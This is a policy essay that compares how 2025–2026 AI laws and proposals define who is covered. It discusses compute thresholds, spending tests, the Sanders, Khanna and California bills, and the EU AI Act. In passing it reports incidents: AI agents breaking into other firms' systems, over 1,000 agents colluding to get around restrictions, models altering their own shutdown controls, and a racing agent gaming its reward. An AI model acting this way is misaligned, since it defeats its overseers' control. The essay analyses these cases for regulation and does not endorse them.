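The precision of a compute threshold also depends on which operations a developer must count. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that narrower methods, such as counting only end-to-end training or ignoring abandoned branches of a project, would let developers hide much of their work from oversight. It also recommends counting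 the compute spent on preparing data and on the teacher models used for distillation, and treating companies that formally build a model together as one developer.

Suppose a teacher model takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a student takes another 2 × 10²⁵ to learn from it. If the developer counts them separately, both are under the American threshold, but if the student's total includes the teacher's, it comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the student is covered. The broader count closes a loophole, but it would also count a small phone model among the world's largest if its teacher was large enough. The dispute resembles the one over what counted toward the FDIC's $30 billion limit.

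### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds still have serious defenders despite these faults. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by LawAI, calls them "currently one of the best options available" for identifying models that may be high-risk and deserve further scrutiny. An estimate of training compute is available while the developer can still change its plans, and checking the total against records of chips and running time is much cheaper than testing a model for dangerous abilities. Caputo adds that large training runs need so much scarce hardware and energy that regulators have found the field relatively transparent and predictable. Regulators lose some of this advantage as capable models get smaller.

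Compute is also a better proxy for ability than the criticism might suggest, at least for models of roughly the same age. Epoch can estimate compute from test scores only because ability and compute are related. It limited the comparison to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and within that group scores predicted compute to within a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute is a much worse proxy when comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

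The European compute threshold covers few models. Epoch lists 33 above it, fewer than one in a hundred of the more than 3,700 models in its database, many of which are old. Regulators can examine 33 models one by one, which they couldn't do with thousands.

A first filter should be set low. If it catches a harmless model, regulators can exempt that model after a closer look, but they may never hear of a dangerous model that the filter misses. The European threshold fits this role better than the American one because it is ten times lower and developers can argue for an exemption. California has no equivalent review for models below 10²⁶. The higher American threshold makes more sense if legislators were mainly worried about burdening developers, as perhaps they were.

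The harm from a misplaced threshold also depends on what the law requires of developers above it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The compute threshold is a rule, but many of the duties it triggers are closer to standards. Bailey (2026), in *Regulating the Frontier*, an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". If he is right, a misplaced threshold does little damage as long as it only determines who must publish a safety plan. In November 2026 California went further and released its next steps on mandatory safety standards, according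 to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). As those standards take effect, mistakes about who is covered will do more damage.

### Lines drawn around companies

Legislators can also define the group by company. SB 53 does so in part through its revenue test, which spares small firms the strictest duties even as training budgets rise. Regulators can check revenue easily because companies already keep accounts, and nobody has to decide whether a teacher model's compute counts. But revenue is an even worse indicator of danger than compute. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train one of the most capable models in the world and still escape the strictest duties for years because it sold nothing.

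Spending is probably closer to what legislators care about, because a company can't build the most advanced models without it. A separate Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models, with yearly spending on AI research or compute as a possible trigger. Under such a law, a leading developer would have duties even for a small reasoning model that used little training compute, and would gain nothing by splitting one large training run into several.

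A spending threshold also covers more companies as AI budgets grow. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a threshold of $10 billion a year on AI research and development. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for serving customers rather than research, but a leading developer could still have gone from far below the threshold to far above it in three years. At Anthropic's recent growth of fourfold a year, a company that spends $1 billion a year would reach $10 billion a year in 20 months.

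The LessWrong essay concedes a more basic weakness, that abilities spread from large developers to smaller ones through distillation and through models whose parameters anyone can download, sometimes before a spending threshold would catch it. The essay therefore proposes extending the law to new developers when a mid-sized company demonstrates a dangerous ability, when someone releases a capable open model, or after documented misuse. These additions would cover more of the risk, but they would require deciding what counts as a dangerous ability, which a spending threshold was supposed to avoid.

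Several proposals set thresholds for both the model and the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a federal blueprint in August 2026 that keeps the 10²⁶ compute threshold and limits the law to a handful of well-resourced developers. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* also proposes covering only the largest systems and developers. Requiring both conditions reduces over-inclusion, but each added condition gives a risky developer another way to fall outside the law. Legislators more worried about under-inclusion would cover any developer that met either condition.

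### Testing the model itself

Regulators could assess directly what a model can do instead of relying on proxies such as training compute. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 describes the harms California's legislators had in mind, including a model evading its developer's control and a model acting without human involvement in a way that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. A good test might detect at least some of these behaviors, which training compute does not measure.

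Some precautions, though, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, have to be in place before there is a finished model to test. Tests also go out of date as models improve. If legislators fixed a cutoff score in law, developers could train their models to score just below it. If they wrote "dangerous capabilities" instead, someone would have to decide later what that meant.

In California, the committee's July 2025 amendments required developers above the compute line to set their own capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeds them and document their response. Legislators therefore don't have to write a test for abilities they don't understand. But a company can set itself a lenient threshold, and developers below the compute line don't have to set one.

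## How the AI bills of 2026 draw their lines

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that some of their AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, had broken into other companies' systems. Public alarm grew in September, and legislators in the United States and Britain responded with bills, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

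The table lists the main American proposals, along with a draft treaty from the year before.

| Proposal | Main line | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | No superintelligent system, and none with a "precursor" trait | Introduced in Congress in September 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | No model that improves itself, until an agency approves | Planned as of late September 2026 |
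| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Outside evaluation above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a power to block releases that risk mass harm | A draft the company was promoting in October 2026 |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
| McNerney's pause (California) | No development of self-improving AI for a time | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
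| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Published in 2025, with no government signed up |

The AI bills of 2026 differ in how hard their wording was to draft, whether a voter could follow it, what an enforcer would have to prove, and whom each bill would cover by mistake.

### Six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed a ban that most voters could explain after hearing it once. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

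They would have more trouble saying what superintelligence is, because the sponsors have described it in two ways. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announces a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence." *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, also covers systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

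The difference between matching a person's abilities and surpassing them may already matter. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means a system about as capable as a person at most mental work. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition could cover a model that people were already using. A prosecutor would still have to settle which person the model had to match, since an average adult and a leading specialist are very different standards.

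The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who read the text for Reason, reports that it lists six "precursor" traits, described as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and using it only inside a company would count as deploying it. The first trait is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Another is the ability to hack into computers.

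By Kaplow's test, much of this ban is a standard, because an official or court would have to decide afterwards how much acceleration counts as "greatly". It looks like a bright-line rule because it is a flat ban with no balancing of costs and benefits. The ban is absolute once a system has a given trait, but its wording is vague about when a system has that trait. Britain's dogs Act worked in much the same way, with a flat ban on dogs of an undefined "type".

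Open wording also made the bill quick to draft. The sponsors unveiled it 20 days after announcing it, about as long as Kenneth Baker took to bring his promised dog ban to a Commons debate. Nobody knows which abilities would produce superintelligence, so the drafters might not have written a precise list even with more time. But they could probably have defined some of their terms. Schlangen notes that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI, once without defining it.

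### Whether the ban covers models already in use

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already have. He notes that when the sponsors announced the bill, they said current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits the bill lists.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also provided some independent evidence on the first trait. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but he points out that a prosecutor who proved that a model automates research wouldn't have to settle that question.

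A defense lawyer could answer that automating "the process" means automating all of it, so a model that does half the work under human direction would not count. This reading is at least plausible, and it would exempt many current models. The sponsors' press statements count against it, although a court might give them little weight. If the broad reading won, the prohibition on possession could make it illegal for a university just to keep a capable coding model it had downloaded.

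The sponsors probably would not consider all of this over-inclusive, because they think current models are dangerous. Sanders's office says that in July more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also quotes promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to make them keep those promises.

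The sponsors' summary suggests a milder outcome for existing models than Schlangen fears. The new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, but for other frontier systems it would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or making unauthorized cyberattacks. The sponsors may therefore expect companies to repair today's models and keep them. If so, a grace period for repairs would fit their purpose better than an immediate ban on possession.

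Supporters also answer the complaint about vagueness. The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. The petition adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. That is a good reason to ban the warning signs of superintelligence rather than superintelligence itself, and it fits the earlier finding that permanent harm favors acting before the facts are known. It is a weaker reason for leaving the warning signs undefined, since experts could settle what they mean before anyone risked prison.

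The penalties make this more pressing. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm. According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A prosecutor might therefore only have to show that an executive knew a model might have one of the traits and went ahead anyway.

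Montana's court struck down a speed law for vagueness when much less was at stake, and a convicted engineer would certainly argue that this law is vague too. Long before any trial, companies would probably be more cautious than the law requires, as Posner expects of people under a vague duty. The sponsors might welcome that caution, but software that helps researchers find flaws in AI models also speeds up AI research, so an overly cautious company might drop some of its safety work along with its other research.

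Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much narrower AI laws. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Banning models that improve themselves

In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing, broader bill. That bill doesn't define recursive self-improvement, but a narrow ban would have to, because it would have no other traits to rely on.

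Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has gone a little further toward a bright-line rule. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Khanna had shared a summary of the bill with CNBC, so the final wording could be tighter.

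The ban on a model altering its own shutdown controls would be much easier to enforce than the ban on self-improvement. Altering the controls is a specific act that a good log would record, so an investigator could find the change, establish when it happened and check whether a person ordered it. Self-improvement comes in degrees. An engineer may ask a model to write some code for its successor, then let it design and run the experiments while she approves the results, and eventually stop reading the results. A legislator can draw the line anywhere in this progression, but the phrase "recursively self-improve" doesn't specify where.

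If the test were whether a human took part, a company could technically pass it by employing someone to approve several hundred changes an hour without understanding them. An enforcer would then have to prove that the approval was a sham, which requires the kind of judgment a bright-line rule is meant to avoid.

Khanna's criminal penalties are more precise. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, or logging or containment systems, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. A jury could understand either offense, and a prosecutor could prove the second largely by showing that the company had no license and that the defendant knew it. The ban on disabling safeguards still needs an exception for maintenance, or it might cover a technician who briefly switches off a faulty logging system to repair it.

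Licensing would make both federal bills clearer over time. Once the agency exists, a company would need to know only whether it has a license, which is easy to check. The agency would make the hard judgments about whom to license and on what terms. Tests for licenses tend to be vague, as Diver noticed, but the vagueness would do less harm here because a developer would get an answer before releasing anything. Until the agency is working, however, the bans would apply and developers would have no one to give them that answer.

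Neither temporary ban has a fixed end date. Each would last until the government had set up an agency and its rules. This is nearly the reverse of a sunset clause, because delay would keep the restriction in force. An administration that disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by doing nothing, while one that liked them could end it quickly with weak rules. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, so a quick end with weak rules seems more likely at present.

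Khanna's bill might also miss Meta, one of the companies whose AI broke into another firm's systems. Stan writes that the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, though that list may be incomplete. Naming companies makes a law about as clear as it can be, but the names go out of date faster than most numerical thresholds do.

Other members of Congress want the government to collect information or issue advice before banning anything. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI's ability to improve itself. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the same institute publish guidelines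 for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that they would be voluntary.

Neither approach would stop a dangerous project. But the monitoring bill would address the main weakness of the bans, the lack of an agreed measure of self-improvement. With a few quarters of reliable data, legislators might be able to write "twice as fast" where the Sanders bill has "greatly". Whether they can safely wait for that data depends on how soon they think self-improvement could get out of control.

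### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Anthropic's draft federal bill contains far more numbers. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the government could block a model's release only if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine the company and its models. The company could pay them as long as the payment didn't affect their independence.

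The draft's numbers probably took little effort to find. The compute threshold comes from Europe, and California's SB 53 uses almost the same casualty and damage figures in its definition of catastrophic risk. Posner expects legislatures to copy in this way, although here a company did the copying. Anthropic told Politico that the bill contains "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June.

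A voter could picture 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses much more easily than 10²⁵ operations, but the harm test is less precise than it seems. Investigators can count the casualties and add up the losses after an accident, but anyone applying the test before a release can only forecast them, and neither figure specifies how likely the harm has to be.

Suppose one model has a one-in-ten chance of enabling a cyberattack that costs $900 million, and another has a one-in-100,000 chance of enabling one that costs $2 billion. The expected loss is $90 million from the first model and $20,000 from the second. If any risk at all were enough to block a model, the government could block the second but not the first. If officials ignored very small risks, they would have to choose a cutoff, and companies would learn it only when officials applied it. The likelihood that makes a model too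 risky to release is therefore a standard, even though the number of casualties is fixed in advance.

The Department of Commerce would therefore have to defend a forecast about something that had never happened. A developer could hire its own experts to produce a lower forecast. The outside evaluators would help the department, especially if they had examined the company for years, but they would also be estimating.

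The harm test could also exclude the kind of incident that prompted the bills. Breaking into another company's computers is serious, but it will usually injure nobody and cost much less than $1 billion. To block a model because of such a break-in, officials would have to persuade a court that the incident revealed a risk of something far worse. Tom's Hardware adds that the proposal would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, so if the department were unwilling to act, even a strong case might not be pursued.

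David Sacks, who doubted that 10²⁵ was still the frontier, also warned that the bill would reach beyond the largest technology companies. He has a point, since some models above that line come from companies few people would call AI giants.

How much this matters depends on what happens to a model that crosses the line. Under Anthropic's draft, a harmless model above 10²⁵ would be evaluated, but the government could not block it. A low threshold makes sense because the compute line is a first filter. The evaluations could still be a real burden on a smaller developer, while a company of Anthropic's size could easily pay for them. Dickinson argues that laws on new technology tend to protect established firms, so a safety bill written by one deserves some suspicion. A sliding fee or public funding for the evaluators would address much of the objection without raising the threshold.

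### California's "speed limits" for AI

On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. State senators introduced their own bills when the new session opened on December 7.

Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented their bill as a way to set "speed limits", a phrase used in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The comparison is easy for voters to grasp. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the bill's provisions. Leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for making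 models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would cap the share of computing power companies could devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

A share of computing power is harder to measure than a car's speed. The total is fairly easy to establish from a company's chips and their running time, but the part spent on self-improvement depends on which uses count. An invented company with 1,000 units of computing power might use 50 for agents that run research on their own, 150 for assistants that help human researchers write code, 200 for older models that produce training data for a new one, and the other 600 to serve customers. Its share is 5 percent if only the independent agents count, 20 percent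 if the assistants count too, and 40 percent if the training data is also included. Under a cap of 10 percent, whether the company has broken the law depends on the definition, and an evaluator could verify every figure in the monthly report without resolving that question.

A cap on a share also treats large and small companies differently. A company with 1,000 units of computing power could use 90 for self-improvement and stay under 10 percent, while a research laboratory with 100 units would break the law by using 30, a third as much. Any company could lower its share by serving more customers. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, the office would have to cut the cap by about 24 percent each quarter to keep the permitted amount constant. A limit on the amount would avoid both problems, but it would need a number that suited companies of very different sizes.

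The compulsory wait is easier to apply. An enforcer would compare the date when a model was ready with the date when the company first used it to train another. Companies might argue about when a model was ready, or describe a new model as an update to an old one. The wait would also be predictably over-inclusive, because it would hold back a model that was safer than the one it replaced. That may be acceptable if the delay is a few weeks.

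It is still unclear how much of this is a bright-line rule. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), a report published a day later, describes powers that the emergency office could use only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit research, restrict the use of AI to automate it, or require companies to spend a set percentage of their computing power on reducing risk. Companies can plan around caps that apply from the start. But if the office needs a finding first, every numerical requirement would depend on a standard, and companies could challenge the finding in court before obeying any cap.

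Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he did not name them. Limiting a law to five companies keeps the regulator's workload constant, unlike a fixed compute threshold, which covers more models each year. But the bill would select labs by relative speed rather than danger, so the sixth-fastest might train a very dangerous model and avoid coverage. The fifth would remain covered even if the whole industry slowed down. Somebody would also have to measure speed, and a company near the boundary would have reason to look slow.

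Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would pause all development of recursive self-improvement. A voter could understand a pause more easily than a percentage cap, but a pause makes the definition of self-improvement even more important. If an evaluator wrongly counts a coding assistant as self-improvement, the company loses part of its allowance under a cap, whereas under a pause the assistant becomes illegal. A companion measure would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. They would probably come from the system of independent assessments that Newsom approved when he signed McNerney's SB 813, which the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* calls the first of its kind in the country.

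California can already act after an incident under its existing laws. In November Bonta's office sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately and had been slow to disclose what happened. "Adequately" is a flexible standard, and it may take years for the case to establish what it required in the summer of 2026. Bonta supports Becker's bill as a way to address the causes beforehand. The lawsuit may still help legislators, because evidence about how the models escaped would show them which precautions are worth writing into law.

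### A number that rival governments could check

A developer that slows down in California may worry about competitors in China, and both federal bans would direct the United States to seek international agreements. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Khanna consulted on his bill, published a draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.

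A numerical threshold is more valuable in a treaty than in most domestic laws. Within a country, a regulator can demand a company's records, and a court can settle what a vague word means. A government that suspects another usually has neither option. The convention on nuclear accidents used a test of "significance", which allowed a country to argue that a release did not matter. If a treaty banned "dangerous" training, each side would judge its own projects more leniently than its rival's, and neither could prove the other wrong.

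Compute depends on chips, which inspectors can physically look for. The total can't exceed the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time they run, so inspectors can calculate a maximum without seeing the model or the company's methods. Both governments care about secrecy, and an honest one could show that it was complying without revealing much.

The draft would require members to register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If each chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a cluster of 10,000 would take less than three days. Small groups of chips are therefore a minor concern, but annual visits to a large data center would not be enough. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring, or hardware that restricts what the chips can do.

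A numerical limit helps only if both sides can measure compliance. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, while scientists disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from its seismic waves. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to verify it. A compute limit would lead to a similar dispute if one country hid chips or reported working chips as idle.

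The proposed line would cover many harmless projects. Developers had already trained dozens of models with more than ten times as much compute, and people use them every day without disaster. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to existing applications, but their proposal would stop a company from training a new model of that size, even for a purpose nobody feared. Both governments might accept this restriction in exchange for a line they could both see, as drivers accept a 55 mph limit on an empty road.

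Better training methods are a greater threat to the agreement. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, after three years a permitted run of 10²⁴ would match one that once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban has to rely on judgment, because a promising training idea needs no data center and experts may disagree about where it leads. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

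## Designs that combine a fixed line with later judgment

The draft treaty on superintelligence backs up its compute limit with a research ban that relies on judgment. Legislators in a hurry can combine a fixed line with later judgment in at least five ways. These designs differ most in what happens if nobody does the later work, a real possibility once a crisis has passed.

| Device | Example | If nobody acts later |
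|---|---|---|
| Placeholder number | The 2023 executive order on AI | The placeholder stays |
| Presumption a developer may rebut | EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | The model stays covered |
| Number an official may change | EU AI Act, Article 51 | The old number stays |
| Broad duty behind a list | Chemical Weapons Convention | The duty still covers what the list omits |
| Sunset clause | Patriot Act | The law ends |

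### A number until an agency chooses one

In President Biden's order, the 10²⁶ line applied only until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, which it was then to "update as needed on a regular basis". LawAI points out that applying the order's verbal description of dangerous models required a subjective evaluation of each one. A developer could check the number against its own records.

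Lawmakers in a hurry can write a placeholder with little effort because the agency does the demanding inquiry afterwards. The earlier invented figures, with 200 acts over five years, illustrate the placeholder's value. Here the alternative is a standard that nobody has defined, and in the first column the agency writes the well-made rule after one year.

| Five-year cost | Agency acts after a year | Agency never acts |
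|---|---|---|
| Hurried number as placeholder | 1,170 | 1,870 |
| Standard with no content | 1,392 | 3,020 |

The placeholder costs less in both columns because people have a line to follow while they wait. The hurried number's error cost would have to reach about 13.5 per act, instead of 8, before the empty standard did better. But if the agency never acts, the placeholder costs 700 more than it should.

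That is roughly what happened in the United States. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a reporting rule that kept the stopgap threshold of 10²⁶, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order. California then kept the same threshold in SB 53.

Europe's experience shows the risk of leaving details for later without an interim rule. Companies were to rely on detailed technical specifications to meet the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. The bodies writing the specifications missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The first specification appeared in October 2026. By then legislators had postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because the specifications were late.

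### SB 1047 from May to August

California's vetoed SB 1047 also used a placeholder, and its drafts show that legislators worried first about covering too little and then about covering too much. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 10²⁶ model of 2024 on common benchmarks. The second test was a standard, and it would have covered smaller models as training methods improved.

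After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced its performance test with a cost test. For a model to be covered, its training now had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuned versions of covered models had their own, lower limits. LawAI notes that the cost test changed nothing at first, because a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million. The test would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

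Two hypothetical models from 2027 show the difference. One takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and $80 million to train. The other takes only 10²⁵ operations but performs as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶, which is plausible if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. The May draft would cover both models, and the final version would cover neither.

From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have replaced the compute threshold, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. The agency could therefore have narrowed the law much more easily than it could have widened it. At the first model's prices, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, so it would have stayed exempt however far the agency lowered the compute threshold.

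The bill handled delay well. If the agency had missed the 2027 date, the original numbers would have stayed in force until it acted. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody knows whether the agency would have acted.

### A presumption that developers can rebut

The EU's 10²⁵ line is a presumptive rule, like California's lower speed limits. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above the line is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the European market. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the line, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the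 Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays covered. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025), its note on the Commission's guidelines, that the burden of proof is on the developer.

Below the line, the burden falls on the Commission rather than the developer. The Commission can designate a smaller model after considering criteria such as its test results and number of users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model of proteins trained with 10²⁴ operations. Designation could therefore cover the specialized biology models that a general compute threshold misses, if they count as general-purpose. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

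The Act is less clear about what a developer above the line has to disprove. It defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that such capabilities are necessary but not enough, because a model must also pose systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. On that reading, a developer could succeed by showing either that its model is well behind the most advanced ones or that it poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. The first argument gets easier to make every year that the line is unchanged. If the Commission accepted it from every developer entitled to make it, rebuttals would no longer be exceptional.

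The timetable creates another difficulty, because developers may have to notify the Commission before they finish training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run begins that it will cross the line. Since the arguments accompany the notification, a developer might have to argue that a model is harmless before the model exists. The best evidence would come from tests of the finished model, months later.

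A presumption saves legislators work because they can choose a rough number and leave the regulator to sort out the exceptions. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With the same number of staff, GovAI's forecast for the end of 2028 would mean three to nine covered models per employee. The July 2026 amendments include a promise of "adequate resources" for the Commission's AI Office, subject to the usual budget process.

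Little public evidence exists on how well rebuttal works. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes private discussions with developers as its first tool of choice. These may settle doubtful cases quickly, but other developers can't learn from them as they could from published decisions. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, which would show the results but not the reasoning. The Commission also depends on developers to report their compute honestly. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarizes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check these reports.

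### A number that officials can change

The Commission can also change the threshold. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much faster than passing a new law. According to a Commission Q&A page, it could change the number or add other thresholds.

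By late November 2026 it had apparently done neither. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk moved down the list. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) noted that the Commission still had not committed to a change in April 2026. The July amendments did not change the threshold, and Uuk's summary of a November meeting between the Commission and member governments mentions no change.

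The legislature was supposed to be slower than the Commission, but it amended the Act before the Commission used its power to update the line. The Commission may have held back partly because it would first have to decide whether the line should track the most advanced AI or a level of risk. Erben and colleagues also cite a regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with AI as reasons to raise the line. Negotiators facing a deadline in 2023 agreed on a number without settling its purpose, and nobody can update the number without reopening that question. Britain's aviation regulator had an easier task with its volcanic ash limit because everyone knew what the limit was for and grounded fleets made every day of delay expensive.

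Erben and colleagues recommend raising the line to 10²⁶, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so each review would have to allow for a doubling before the next one. They also suggest setting the line by a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it would move without any official having to act. That formula would currently put the line at about 5 × 10²⁵.

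But under a formula, if one company trained a model with ten times as much compute as anyone before, the line would rise tenfold and exempt its competitors' models, even though they had become no safer. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest training runs, which companies often keep secret.

California's SB 53 has a weaker version of this design. The state's Department of Technology must reassess the law's definitions each year, beginning by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes a bill. Senator Becker's proposed caps on self-improvement would give officials far more power, because an emergency office would adjust the caps every quarter.

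### When the measure stops working

Changing the number in a rule helps only while what it measures still matters. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on LawAI's website, compares laws with a boat-racing program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to win races but rewarded for scoring points. The program learned to drive in circles collecting the same bonuses, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire. The article argues that laws fail in a similar way when a proxy stops tracking its purpose, and that this happens often with new technology because drafters have to guess how it will develop.

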